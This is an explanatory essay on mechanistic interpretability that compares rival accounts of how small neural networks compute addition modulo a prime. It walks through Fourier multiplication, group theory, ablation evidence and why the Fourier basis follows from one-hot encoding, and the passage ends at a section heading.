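# How to judge whether an account of a neural network's algorithm is privileged or natural

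## What would make one description of a network better than another?

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to work out how trained neural networks produce their outputs. A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable values, called weights. Training adjusts the weights automatically until the outputs are right, so nobody writes down the procedure the finished network follows, and researchers have to reconstruct it afterwards. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) divides that work into three steps: breaking the network into parts, proposing a role for each part, and testing the proposal. The paper describes even the first step as a central open problem, because researchers don't yet know how to do it correctly.

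The problem already appears in very small networks. The standard test case is modular addition, which means adding two numbers and keeping the remainder after dividing by a fixed number, the modulus. With modulus 12, this is clock arithmetic, where three hours after ten is one. With modulus 113, 100 + 50 gives 37.

*Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) described a network as combining waves of a few frequencies to add modulo 113. *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) named that procedure the Clock, because it amounts to turning a clock hand through two angles. It also found that closely related networks follow another procedure, the Pizza, which works with the midpoint between two points on a circle. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) described the middle of a Pizza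 network as a numerical integral, a sum of thin rectangles that estimates the area under a curve. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) redescribed both Clock and Pizza networks as taking a vote among "approximate cosets", sets of numbers that a unit of the network treats nearly alike.

These descriptions cover more than one set of weights. Zhong and Yip and their colleagues worked modulo 59, and their Pizza networks had a simpler architecture than the network Nanda and colleagues analyzed. But each description matches the answers of the networks it was proposed for, and several descriptions cover the same networks, so matching the answers is not enough to choose between them.

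### The network and its inputs

In the experiment by Nanda and colleagues, the network receives a and b as tokens, items from a fixed vocabulary, as a language model receives words. Each token is one-hot encoded as a list of 113 entries, with a 1 in the token's position and 0 everywhere else, so the number 3 becomes 0, 0, 0, 1, 0, 0 and so on. A forum post, *Short Remark on the (subjective) mathematical ‘naturalness’*, stresses that this encoding removes the number's size and leaves only the position of the 1. Any two different one-hot lists are equally far apart, so nothing in the input marks 3 as closer to 4 than to 90. If the network uses the order of the numbers, that order has to come from the training examples.

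Next, the embedding, a table of weights, replaces each one-hot list with 128 numbers. An attention layer, which moves information between positions in a transformer network, carries the embeddings of a and b to the position where the answer appears. There they feed a hidden layer of 512 units. Each unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs and applies ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. A last set of weights turns the 512 results into 113 logits, one score for each possible answer. The network outputs the answer with the highest score.

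He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, study a version without attention that fits on one line. With one-hot inputs and no separate embedding, the logits for inputs x and y are

f(x, y) = Σₘ ξₘ · ReLU(θₘ[x] + θₘ[y])

Here m runs over the hidden units, θₘ[x] is the weight from token x to unit m, and ξₘ is the list of weights from unit m to the possible answers. The main experiments use modulus 23 and 512 hidden units, so there are 23,552 weights in total to describe.

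There are 113 × 113 = 12,769 pairs of inputs modulo 113. Nanda and colleagues trained a network on 30 per cent of them and held back the rest as a test. The network answered the training pairs correctly early on, but the held-out pairs only after about 10,000 passes through the training set. This delay is called grokking. The network's success on the held-out pairs makes it reasonable to look for an algorithm, since a network that had only stored its training answers would fail them.

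### Groups, subgroups and cosets

Several of the rival descriptions use terms from group theory. A group is a set with an operation that combines any two members into a member of the same set. The operation must be associative, one member must leave every member unchanged when combined with it, and every member must have an inverse that undoes it. The numbers 0 to 5 form a group under addition modulo 6. Adding 0 changes nothing, and adding 2 undoes adding 4, because 4 + 2 leaves remainder 0 when divided by 6. This group is cyclic because repeatedly adding 1 reaches every member before returning to the start.

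A subgroup is a smaller group inside a larger one, with the same operation. Under addition modulo 6, {0, 3} and {0, 2, 4} are subgroups. Adding a fixed number to every member of a subgroup gives a coset. The cosets of {0, 3} are {0, 3}, {1, 4} and {2, 5}, which sort the numbers by remainder after division by 3. The cosets of {0, 2, 4} are the even numbers and the odd numbers.

Cosets allow a shortcut in modular addition. To find 4 + 5 modulo 6, first note that an even number plus an odd one is odd. Then divide 4 and 5 by 3, which leaves remainders of 1 and 2, and these add up to 0 modulo 3. The only number from 0 to 5 that is both odd and divisible by 3 is 3, so that is the answer. The Chinese Remainder Theorem guarantees that this works whenever the modulus splits into factors with no common divisor. But 113 is prime, so the only subgroups of the integers modulo 113 are {0} and the whole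 group. The exact shortcut is therefore unavailable, and McCracken and colleagues need approximate cosets.

### Changing the basis

Describing a network also requires choosing coordinates for its numbers. A basis is a set of directions in which every vector has exactly one list of coordinates. In the usual basis, the vector (5, 3) is 5 steps along one axis and 3 along the other. In the basis made of (1, 1) and (1, −1), its coordinates are 4 and 1, because 4 · (1, 1) + 1 · (1, −1) = (5, 3). Both lists describe the same vector, but some operations look simpler in one basis than in the other. For example, swapping the two entries gives (3, 5), whose coordinates in the second basis are 4 and −1. In that basis, swapping the entries of any vector keeps the first coordinate the same and flips the sign of the second.

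The discrete Fourier transform is a change of basis of this kind for lists of any length n. It rewrites a function g on the numbers 0 to n − 1 as a sum of waves. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a treatment of deep learning theory, gives the formula for a prime modulus, and it holds for every n:

g(x) = Σₖ ĝ(k) · exp(2πikx/n)

The sum runs over k from 0 to n − 1. The coefficient ĝ(k) = (1/n) Σₓ g(x) · exp(−2πikx/n) measures how much of wave k the function contains. Each exponential packs together a cosine and a sine, cos(2πkx/n) + i · sin(2πkx/n). The frequency k is the number of full turns the wave makes as x runs once through all n values. For n = 6 the cosines take these values:

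| Frequency k | x = 0 | x = 1 | x = 2 | x = 3 | x = 4 | x = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | −0.5 | −1 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| 3 | 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 |

Frequencies 4 and 5 repeat the cosines of 2 and 1. Adding the sines at frequencies 1 and 2 gives the six directions needed for a list of six entries. Two of the waves are constant on the cosets discussed earlier. The wave of frequency 3 separates even numbers from odd ones, and the wave of frequency 2 has the same value at 0 and 3, at 1 and 4, and at 2 and 5. Shifting every x by a fixed amount c multiplies wave k by a constant, exp(2πikc/n), without mixing it with any other wave. For n = 2, the transform reduces to the directions (1, 1) and (1, −1), and the shift is the swap from the example above.

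A good choice of basis can greatly shorten a description. He et al. found that the 23 weights from the inputs to any one hidden unit lie almost exactly on a single cosine wave, so three numbers can replace the 23: the wave's frequency, height and phase (the point at which it starts).

A poor choice of basis can hide the structure completely. In *The Discrete-Log Clock*, Nguyen (2026) trained a transformer of the same design to multiply modulo 113. Earlier researchers had found that every frequency was in use for this task, and they had found no compact account. Nguyen relisted the numbers 1 to 112 as successive powers of 3, so that multiplying two numbers means adding their exponents modulo 112. With the same weights, 496 of the 512 hidden units had more than 85 per cent of their Fourier energy at one frequency in the new order, while none did in the ordinary order. The length of a description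 therefore depends on the basis as well as the network, and anyone who prefers a description because it is short needs a reason for choosing that basis. Nguyen's reason is that the basis should match the algebra of the task.

### Accurate, faithful, unique, natural

Researchers who defend a description of a network may be making any of four claims about it, and evidence for one is often poor evidence for the others.

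A description is accurate if it gives the same outputs as the network. A table of all 12,769 sums accurately describes a network that adds perfectly modulo 113. So does the schoolbook rule of adding the two numbers and subtracting 113 if the total is 113 or more.

A faithful description also has to match the network's intermediate steps. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, define faithfulness layer by layer, so the intermediate values an explanation predicts must lie close to the network's activations (the numbers its units produce). They offer the wave account of modular addition as an explanation that might meet this standard. But Yip and colleagues object that earlier work established what enters and leaves the hidden layer without explaining how the ReLU units turn one into the other. On that view, a description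 can be faithful at some layers and leave others unexplained. Faithfulness alone is also easy to achieve. A complete trace of every multiplication the network performs is perfectly faithful, but Ayonrinde and Jaburi concede that it is neither concise nor illuminating.

Uniqueness is the further claim that no incompatible description passes the same tests. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), Méloux and colleagues found that it failed in small networks trained on logical functions. Many different circuits (subsets of a network's parts) reproduced the behaviour perfectly, and a single circuit could be interpreted in several ways. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports non-unique circuits in language models with up to 1.4 billion parameters, but those circuits did the same job, which is a milder failure than two conflicting algorithms. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and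 Transferable?* (2026) found that alternative circuits were common where a language model's answer was uncertain and less common where it was confident.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi disagree, holding that each network has one idealised explanation. They adapt an argument from the philosophy of science that it would be a miracle for an explanation to predict the activations at every layer and survive interventions if it were far from the truth. This is a fair reason to think a successful explanation is roughly true, but a much weaker reason to think there is only one, since two explanations might succeed equally well.

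A natural description is simple in terms that the task, the input encoding or the training process already supplies. The describer's taste is hard to keep out of this judgment, as the word "subjective" in the title of the *Short Remark* post reflects. Ayonrinde and Jaburi go further and argue that the best explanation always depends on the concepts people start from and what they want to do with it. Calling a description privileged is a stronger claim, because it means the description is better than its rivals by a criterion that does not depend on anyone's preferences. A natural description may still be unfaithful to the network. For example, sorting numbers into cosets is a natural way to add modulo 6, but only a particular network's activations can show whether it adds that way.

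### The level of the dispute

Some of the rival descriptions may be compatible because they answer different questions. The usual way to separate these questions comes from the vision researcher David Marr. In *From Computational Theory to Psychology and Neurophysiology* (1976), he distinguished four levels at which one can describe a system that processes information. Using the Fourier transform as one example, he separated what it computes from how to compute it. The fast method for digital computers and the optical method with a laser and photographic plates are different algorithms for the same computation.

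Marr's later book *Vision* (1982) contains the three-level version now in general use. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) restates it for AI systems. The computational level describes the problem and its ideal solution, the algorithmic level describes the representations and steps that approximate that solution, and the implementation level describes how these are physically realised. The teaching page *Marr's Levels of Analysis* uses a cash register as an example. The computational level is the theory of addition, including the rule that the order of the numbers does not matter. The algorithm adds the rightmost digits first and carries, and the implementation is wires and transistors.

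For modular addition, nobody disputes the computational level, at least as far as the task is concerned, and the weights and matrix multiplications at the implementation level can be inspected exactly. The dispute is about the algorithmic level, which is also where Ayonrinde and Jaburi place faithfulness. However, the boundary between the algorithmic and implementation levels is unclear, because Ku and colleagues list circuits and the geometry of activations under implementation, while both sides use them as evidence about the algorithm.

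Descriptions within the algorithmic level can also be finer or coarser. McCracken and colleagues compare their account to a general search procedure that programmers can write with different data structures. On this view, Clock and Pizza are two versions of one program. *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) likewise argues that such networks tend to share one underlying geometry. The numerical integral description fills in one step of the Pizza without changing the rest. Clock and Pizza, however, predict different logits for the same inputs, so measuring the logits can distinguish them.

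### The candidate criteria

Researchers have offered five main grounds for ranking one description above another. The first is the input encoding. The *Short Remark* post argues that one-hot inputs are best thought of as functions on the group, and that the Fourier basis is the one that makes the required operation simple. The second is training, where the better description is the one based on structure that gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts the weights, reliably produces from random starting points. The third is causal testing, in which researchers change something inside the network and check whether the output responds as the description predicts, as Nanda and colleagues did when they deleted chosen frequencies. The fourth is provability. Yip and colleagues rate an explanation by how much it reduces the work of proving a bound on what the network does. The fifth is simplicity,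 measured by how few bits it takes to state the description. Sharkey and colleagues mention this measure as a possible better target for methods that now look for descriptions with few active parts.

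## What is the Fourier account of modular addition?

The Fourier account is Nanda and colleagues' 2023 description of how a network adds modulo 113. They called the procedure Fourier multiplication, and the name Clock came later. Nanda and Lieberum had published a first version as a forum post, *A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of Grokking* (2022). Nanda spent several weeks working out the procedure from the trained weights, according to Nanda's interview on the podcast AXRP (2023).

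Zhong et al., Yip et al. and others have since revised the details, but the 2023 version remains the usual point of comparison. For example, *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) checks newly trained networks against it.

### The algorithm

The idea is to treat each number as an angle. Pick a frequency k, and let the number x stand for kx/113 of a full turn. Adding two numbers then means adding two angles, and whole turns drop out just as multiples of 113 do. Writing w for 2πk/113, the steps are:

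1. Turn a into cos(wa) and sin(wa), and b into cos(wb) and sin(wb).
2. Combine them with the angle-sum identities: cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb), and sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb).
3. Score each candidate answer c by cos(w(a+b−c)), which equals cos(w(a+b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a+b))sin(wc). The score is highest, at 1, when c is the right answer.
4. Repeat this for a few frequencies and add up the scores. The candidate with the highest total wins.

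For example, 100 + 50 is 37 modulo 113. At frequency 14, the number 100 becomes 1400/113 turns, which is 44/113 of a turn after dropping the whole turns. The number 50 becomes 22/113 of a turn, so the sum is at 66/113. The candidate 37 is also at 66/113, so its score is 1.

Step 1 is easy for a network, although it looks difficult. With one-hot inputs, the embedding is a lookup table, which can hold the 113 values of a sine wave as easily as any other 113 values. Steps 3 and 4 are also easy, because cos(wc) and sin(wc) are fixed numbers for each candidate and can be stored as weights. But in step 2 the network has to multiply two quantities that both change with the input, and a layer that only takes weighted sums can't do that. Nanda said on the AXRP podcast that this multiplication is the hard part of the algorithm.

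### Why one frequency is not enough

In principle, a single frequency gives the right answer every time, but by a very small margin. At frequency 14, the candidate 45 is at 65/113 of a turn, right next to the correct 66/113. Its score is cos(2π/113), or about 0.9985, which is only 0.0015 below the right answer's score. Changing the frequency doesn't help because 113 is prime, so any frequency from 1 to 112 spreads the candidates over all 113 positions on the circle, and some wrong answer is always next to the right one.

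Adding a second frequency, 35, rules out this rival. At that frequency, candidate 45 is 54/113 of a turn from the right answer, almost directly opposite, and scores −0.99. The closest rival is now 53, which is 2/113 of a turn away at frequency 14 and 5/113 at frequency 35. A third frequency, 52, gives 53 a score of −0.65. Nanda and colleagues print this value as −0.56, but their formula gives −0.65. The table extends the example to all five frequencies the network used, weighted equally.

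| Frequencies | Score of 37 | Closest wrong answers | Their score | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 1 | 29 and 45 | 0.9985 | 0.0015 |
| 14, 35 | 2 | 21 and 53 | 1.955 | 0.045 |
| 14, 35, 52 | 3 | 85 and 102 | 2.47 | 0.53 |
| 14, 35, 41, 42, 52 | 5 | 21 and 53 | 2.59 | 2.41 |

The gap's size matters because the network turns scores into probabilities with the softmax function, which makes each answer's probability proportional to the exponential of its score. To make the right answer 100 times as probable as the next most probable one, a network with one frequency would have to multiply its scores by about 3,000. With three frequencies a factor of about 9 is enough, and with five a factor of about 2. Large factors need large weights, but training included weight decay, which shrinks every weight a little at each step.

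### Sparsity in the Fourier basis

In the main run, Nanda and colleagues trained the transformer described earlier for 40,000 passes through the 30 per cent training split. They then took the Fourier transform of the trained network's parts to see which frequencies each contained.

The embedding contained substantial amounts of only six of the 56 available frequencies. Five of these (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52) mattered in later layers, and the paper calls them the key frequencies. In the hidden layer, 433 of the 512 units (84.6 per cent) had more than 85 per cent of their variance explained by a single-frequency formula, made up of a constant, waves in a or b alone, and products of one wave in a with one in b. The weights from the hidden units to the answers consisted almost entirely of a cosine and a sine at each key frequency, with a remainder of less than 0.55 per cent of the whole by size.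 At the output, five waves of the form cos(w(a+b−c)) explained 95 per cent of the variance in the more than 1.4 million logits across all input pairs and candidate answers.

Nanda and Lieberum argue that the embedding would contain all frequencies about equally if the Fourier basis were not privileged. This is a good reason to rule out coincidence, but a component can be present without being used, as the sixth frequency in the embedding seems to be. The logits of a network that adds well depend roughly on a+b−c alone, and any function of a+b−c can be written as a sum of waves in a+b−c. The fit to the logits is therefore notable mainly because so few waves are enough.

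Nanda and colleagues repeated the analysis with other moduli, two-layer networks and different amounts of training data, and found variants of the same algorithm in every network that had trained with weight decay and learned to generalise. They then adapted the five-wave formula to each network's own key frequencies. It explained 99 per cent of the variance in the logits of a network trained on 70 per cent of the pairs, but only 64 per cent for one trained on 80 per cent, which had just two key frequencies. When they replaced weight decay with dropout, which switches off random units during training, the embeddings were not sparse in the Fourier basis.

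### Whether the sparse part does the work

Nanda and colleagues tested whether the network depends on these waves by using ablation, which means deleting or replacing a component and measuring how much worse the network performs. Their measure was the loss, which is close to zero when the network gives the right answer a probability close to 1. The loss would be 4.73 if the network gave all 113 answers equal probability.

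| Change to the network | Loss |
|---|---|
| None | 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Keep only the ten key directions (a cosine and a sine per key frequency) in the hidden layer's output | 1.19 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Remove those ten directions and keep the rest | 5.27 |
| Keep only the key frequencies in the logits | 7.24 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Replace the logits with five fitted waves in a+b−c | 4.7 × 10⁻⁸ |

Removing any one key frequency from the logits also raised the loss considerably, while removing any other frequency did no harm. The paper emphasises improvements such as the 70 per cent drop in loss from keeping only the key frequencies in the logits, but the loss was already so close to zero that these make no practical difference to the answers. The most important result is the loss of 5.27 when the ten directions are removed, which is worse than guessing. The network does at least as well as before when only those directions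 are kept. Four more networks with different random starting weights gave the same result, although each used its own three or four key frequencies.

Some of the ablations collect the network's results on all 12,769 pairs in one table, then delete waves from the table. No single run of the network contains such a wave, and Nanda said on AXRP that the procedure was "reasonable to take issue with". Deleting waves from the logits also leaves every earlier step unchanged, so it can't show how the network produced the logits. The test with the ten directions avoids the first problem because it works on one input at a time. *Grokking Can Be Steered* partly addresses the second by keeping or removing frequencies at the input end of networks that add modulo 31. It compares the strongest frequencies with randomly chosen ones and finds that the networks rely on a small set.

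### Following the algorithm through training

Nanda and colleagues also turned the ablations into two measures to track during training. Restricted loss is the loss when only a constant and the waves in a+b at the key frequencies remain in the logits, and it measures how well the Fourier part would do alone. Excluded loss is the loss on the training pairs after deleting the key frequencies, and it measures how much the network still relies on memorised answers. This assumes that memorisation is spread thinly over all frequencies, so that deleting a few hardly affects it. Nanda conceded on AXRP that this isn't entirely obvious.

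For roughly the first 1,400 passes, the training loss and the excluded loss fell together, as they would if the network were memorising. Between then and about pass 9,400, the training and test losses barely moved, but the excluded loss rose and the restricted loss began to fall. The network was coming to depend on the key frequencies while its test loss was still high. The test loss then dropped suddenly between about 9,400 and 14,000 passes, as weight decay removed the memorised answers.

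This is some of the better evidence for the account because it covers training as well as the finished network. Nanda and colleagues identified the key frequencies from the final weights, then used them to find a gradual change behind an apparently sudden improvement during training. However, they needed the finished network to know which frequencies to track, and they could not predict when the sudden improvement would come. Both measures are also computed from the logits, so they don't test how the network multiplies.

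### The multiplication step

The evidence on step 2 is more mixed. Nanda and colleagues checked the result of the multiplication by looking at what the output weights read from the hidden layer. For the cosine at frequency 14, they found

44.6 cos(wa)cos(wb) − 43.6 sin(wa)sin(wb)

plus smaller terms. The two coefficients are nearly equal and have opposite signs, as the identity for cos(w(a+b)) requires. Across all ten directions, a single wave in a+b explained between 93 and 98 per cent of the variance. They then replaced the 433 well-fitted hidden units with their single-frequency formulas, which raised the loss by only 3 per cent. Keeping only the waves in a+b from those formulas lowered it by 77 per cent. So the hidden layer's output does contain the right products in the right proportions, and the network uses them.

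How the products get there is a separate matter. Part of the answer is in the attention layer, which has four heads that work in parallel. Each head blends a vector v(a) for the first number with a vector v(b) for the second, in proportions that depend on the inputs. The first number's share is close to 0.5 + g(a) − g(b), where g is a wave of one frequency, so the blend is

½(v(a) + v(b)) + (g(a) − g(b))(v(a) − v(b))

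Multiplying out the last two brackets gives terms such as g(a)v(b), a wave in a times a wave in b, which is the kind of product used in step 2. But only two heads gave such products, one at frequency 35 and the other at frequency 52. The other two heads had almost the same vectors and opposite waves in their shares, so their products cancelled and they only strengthened the single waves. The products at frequencies 14, 41 and 42 must therefore come from the ReLU units.

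A ReLU unit can produce products because ReLU(z) equals half of z plus half of |z|. The absolute value rises on both sides of zero, much as z² does, and (x + y)² contains the product 2xy. But the unit also produces terms that step 2 doesn't use. Nanda and Lieberum wrote out the first hidden unit, which works at frequency 42, and its product terms include −10 cos(wa)cos(wb) + 38 sin(wa)sin(wb). Because these coefficients are far from equal and opposite, the expression equals −24 cos(w(a+b)) + 14 cos(w(a−b)), and the second term depends on the difference between the inputs, which doesn't help find their sum. The output weights have to cancel these unwanted terms across many units. The checks above show that they mostly do, but not how the ReLU units come to have coefficients that make this possible.

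Nanda and Lieberum called the details of the multiplication "highly convoluted" and left them to an accompanying notebook. Nanda later commented on the post that some details of even this small model were not fully understood. Yip and colleagues were referring to this gap when they called the hidden layer a black box.

What attention and the hidden layer each compute can also differ between networks. Kim, Park and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic*, trained an image generator to add modulo 23, using pictures of the letters A to W to represent the numbers. They found that the products were already dominant before the hidden layer applied its nonlinear function, so attention seems to do the multiplying in that network. The products again had the signs and pairings that the identities require.

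*Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) later proved that ReLU units can perform modular addition without attention. In the network it considers, the input weights are cosine waves with random phases, and each unit's output weights are a cosine wave whose phase is the sum of its two input phases. Averaging over many such units cancels the unwanted terms and leaves a multiple of cos(w(a+b−c)), so the probability of a correct answer approaches 1 as the number of units grows. This makes the 2023 account plausible for frequencies 14, 41 and 42, where attention did not supply the products. But the proof assumes weights chosen in advance. Whether a trained layer of 512 units works the same way depends on the phases it learned, which the 2023 study did not analyse.

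## Does the Fourier basis follow from how the inputs are encoded?

Nanda and colleagues found sine and cosine waves in a network although they had built no waves into it. In the forum post *Short Remark on the (subjective) mathematical 'naturalness'*, Spencer Becker-Kahn argues that this is less surprising than it looks. The post appeared on LessWrong in about June 2023, after Nanda and Lieberum posted their first account on 15 August 2022. Becker-Kahn describes it as quick notes after an exchange on Twitter and warns that it may contain mistakes. The mathematics is standard and correct, but it is less clear how much it explains about a trained network.

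### From one-hot lists to convolution

Nanda and Lieberum's summary described the model as trained to map x and y to x + y modulo 113. Becker-Kahn's post begins by calling this description misleading, because the network receives two one-hot lists rather than the numbers x and y. The full notebook and the 2023 paper make this clear.

A one-hot list with its 1 at position x can be read as a function of position, called the indicator function of x and written 1_x. Its value 1_x(t) is 1 when t = x and 0 everywhere else. The ideal output is also an indicator function, 1_(x+y), with its 1 at the right answer. The task is therefore to turn 1_x and 1_y into 1_(x+y).

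Convolution does exactly this. It combines two lists f and g into a new list, whose entry at position t adds up the products f(t − s) · g(s) over every s. In other words, it collects all pairs of positions that sum to t. For two indicators, with all subtraction modulo p, this gives

(1_x ∗ 1_y)(t) = Σₛ 1_x(t − s) · 1_y(s)

The factor 1_y(s) is zero unless s = y, so only one term survives, which is 1_x(t − y). That term equals 1 when t − y = x, meaning t = x + y, and 0 otherwise. Hence

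1_x ∗ 1_y = 1_(x+y)

Adding two numbers modulo p is the same thing as convolving their one-hot lists.

### From convolution to multiplication

The Fourier transform turns every convolution into a product. To keep the formulas short, leave out the factor 1/n from the definition given earlier, so that ĝ(k) = Σₜ g(t) · exp(−2πikt/p). The transform of f ∗ g at frequency k is then

Σₜ Σₛ f(t − s) · g(s) · exp(−2πikt/p)

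Now write r for t − s, so that t = r + s. The exponential splits into exp(−2πikr/p) · exp(−2πiks/p), and the double sum splits with it:

[Σᵣ f(r) · exp(−2πikr/p)] · [Σₛ g(s) · exp(−2πiks/p)] = f̂(k) · ĝ(k)

Only the term t = x is nonzero in the sum that defines the transform of 1_x, so the transform at frequency k is exp(−2πikx/p), a point on the unit circle. Multiplying the transforms of 1_x and 1_y gives exp(−2πikx/p) · exp(−2πiky/p) = exp(−2πik(x + y)/p), which is the transform of 1_(x+y).

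This is the Clock in different notation. With w = 2πk/p, the transform of 1_x is cos(wx) − i · sin(wx). Multiplying it by cos(wy) − i · sin(wy) gives a real part of cos(wx)cos(wy) − sin(wx)sin(wy) and an imaginary part of −(sin(wx)cos(wy) + cos(wx)sin(wy)). These are the two angle-sum identities the network needs.

A small case shows all the steps. Take p = 5, x = 3 and y = 4, so the right answer is 2. At frequency 1, the transform of 1_3 is −0.809 + 0.588i and the transform of 1_4 is 0.309 + 0.951i. Their product has real part (−0.809)(0.309) − (0.588)(0.951) = −0.809 and imaginary part (−0.809)(0.951) + (0.588)(0.309) = −0.588. To find which number this stands for, compare it with the transform of each candidate by multiplying real part by real part and imaginary part by imaginary part, then adding:

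| Candidate c | Transform of 1_c at frequency 1 | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | −0.809 |
| 1 | 0.309 − 0.951i | 0.309 |
| 2 | −0.809 − 0.588i | 1 |
| 3 | −0.809 + 0.588i | 0.309 |
| 4 | 0.309 + 0.951i | −0.809 |

The product matches candidate 2 exactly. Averaging the scores over all five frequencies, 0 to 4, gives 1 for candidate 2 and exactly 0 for the others, which is the one-hot list of the answer.

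### Why the basis is essentially unique

Becker-Kahn recalls from a course on the analysis of Boolean functions that the Fourier basis is "essentially unique". If other changes of basis could do the same job, the Fourier basis would be only one convenient choice. The post doesn't prove uniqueness, but *Discovering Transforms* (Bamieh, 2018), a tutorial on how someone who had never seen the Fourier transform could find it, gives a proof.

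An operation is diagonal in a basis if it only multiplies each basis vector by a number. The basis vectors are then eigenvectors of the operation, and the numbers are its eigenvalues. The claim is that the Fourier waves are the only basis in which every convolution is diagonal.

The shift by one place turns a list v into the list with v(t − 1) at position t. This is convolution with the indicator 1_1, so any basis that makes every convolution diagonal has to make the shift diagonal. If v is an eigenvector of the shift with eigenvalue λ, then v(t − 1) = λ · v(t) at every position. Since n shifts return the original list, v(t) = λⁿ · v(t). Because v is not zero everywhere, λⁿ = 1. This equation has exactly n solutions, λ = exp(−2πik/n) for k from 0 to n − 1.

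For each solution λ, the relation v(t − 1) = λ · v(t) determines every entry of the eigenvector from v(0), giving v(t) = v(0) · exp(2πikt/n), which is wave k. The shift therefore has n different eigenvalues with a single direction for each, so any basis that makes it diagonal must consist of the n waves.

The last step is to show that every other convolution also just multiplies each wave by a number. Convolving a list with g adds up shifted copies of the list, with weight g(s) on the copy shifted by s places. Shifting wave k by s places multiplies it by exp(−2πiks/n), so convolving it with g multiplies it by Σₛ g(s) · exp(−2πiks/n), which is ĝ(k).

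The shift determines the basis only because its eigenvalues are all different. Modulo 6, the shift by two places multiplies waves 1 and 4 by the same number, so any mixture of those two waves is also an eigenvector, and this shift alone does not determine the basis. Bamieh notes that, modulo n, a shift by q places is enough whenever q and n have no common factor. Modulo 113, that covers every shift from 1 to 112.

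The proof also depends on convolutions commuting, meaning that their order makes no difference. For groups where order matters, such as permutations, no single basis makes every convolution diagonal, and the best available form has small blocks along the diagonal instead of single numbers.

### The freedom that remains

The Fourier basis is only "essentially" unique. Its waves can come in any order, because the proof doesn't rank the frequencies, and each wave can be multiplied by any nonzero complex number, which changes its height and starting point. That multiplier must be 1 if we require the transform of a convolution to equal the product of the transforms exactly, without an extra constant like the one the factor 1/n would have introduced.

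A network's weights are real numbers, though, which leaves more freedom in choosing a basis. Waves k and n − k combine into a cosine and a sine of the same frequency, which span a plane. Shifting by one place rotates that plane by k/n of a turn. Apart from the constant wave and, when n is even, the alternating wave, the shift maps no real vector to a multiple of itself, so the proof determines the plane but not the axes within it. The pair cos(2πkt/n + φ) and sin(2πkt/n + φ) is an equally good choice of axes for every phase φ.

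Modulo 113, the argument therefore picks out one constant direction and 56 planes, and it rules out almost every other way of dividing up the 113 dimensions. But it doesn't specify the phases that He and colleagues found in individual hidden units, and those phases determine whether the unwanted terms from a layer of ReLU units cancel.

### Clocks and powers of ten

One reader of the post argued that the algorithm is natural because people already learn modular arithmetic as clock arithmetic. In this picture, the network turns the hour hand of a 113-hour clock by x hours and then by y hours. It differs from ordinary clock arithmetic mainly in the last step, where the network tests each candidate answer by turning the hand back that many hours and checking how close it comes to zero. Another reader objected that a clock suggests rotation matrices more than a Fourier basis. The first reader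 replied that the stored cosines and sines are the coordinates of the tip of the hand, and that the word "Fourier" is needed only because several hands move at different speeds. The objection makes little difference, because a rotation matrix in the plane consists of the same cosine and sine.

A further comment started from the rule that 10^x · 10^y = 10^(x+y), which turns addition into multiplication. In digits, 10^3 is a 1 followed by three zeros, so giving each digit its own axis produces the one-hot encoding of 3. Before any carrying, long multiplication combines the digits of two numbers by convolution, and a well-known method for multiplying very large numbers speeds this up with the Fourier transform. Taking the remainder after dividing by 99,999 reproduces the wrap-around of addition modulo 5. For example, 10^3 · 10^4 = 10^7, which leaves a remainder of 100, or 10^2, just as 3 + 4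 = 2 modulo 5.

Both comments make the algorithm easier to remember, and the one about powers of ten shows that programmers already used the same trick elsewhere, but neither adds evidence about the network.

### Where the group comes from

The derivation assumes a group structure that the encoding does not contain. In the convolution formula, t − s means subtraction modulo 113, so the positions must already form a group. Becker-Kahn introduces this structure by treating the indicators as functions on the group. The network receives 113 unrelated tokens and has to learn the group structure from the 30 per cent of the addition table in its training set.

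This gap is easier to see with the help of a commenter who defended one-hot encoding as the most general way to place a set of objects in a vector space. Mathematicians call the result the free vector space on the set, where "free" means that it imposes no linear relations between the objects. If the input were the number itself, every linear map would have to send 3 to the sum of where it sends 1 and 2, because 3 is the sum of 1 and 2. With one-hot encoding, a linear map can send each token anywhere, so the embedding can put the tokens around a circle, scatter them at random, or line them up by size, as Rohin Shah expected for ordinary addition.

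This is a good answer to the suspicion that one-hot encoding builds in the Fourier basis. But an encoding that allows every arrangement equally can't explain why the network learns one in particular.

Nguyen's multiplication experiment supports this reading. Nguyen kept the encoding, architecture and training settings used for addition, apart from excluding zero, and changed the task to multiplication. The Gini coefficient was used to measure how unevenly the embedding's strength was spread over the frequencies. It is 0 for a perfectly even spread and close to 1 when a few frequencies have nearly all the strength. It was 0.07 for the ordinary Fourier waves and 0.58 for the waves that belong to multiplication, with peaks at four frequencies. Multiplication of the nonzero numbers modulo 113 is also a group operation, so Becker-Kahn's derivation still works with 1_(xy) in place of 1_(x+y), and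 it gives the multiplication waves. The basis therefore depends on the group in the task, and the one-hot encoding matters because it leaves the network free to use that group.

### Convolution is not the only solution

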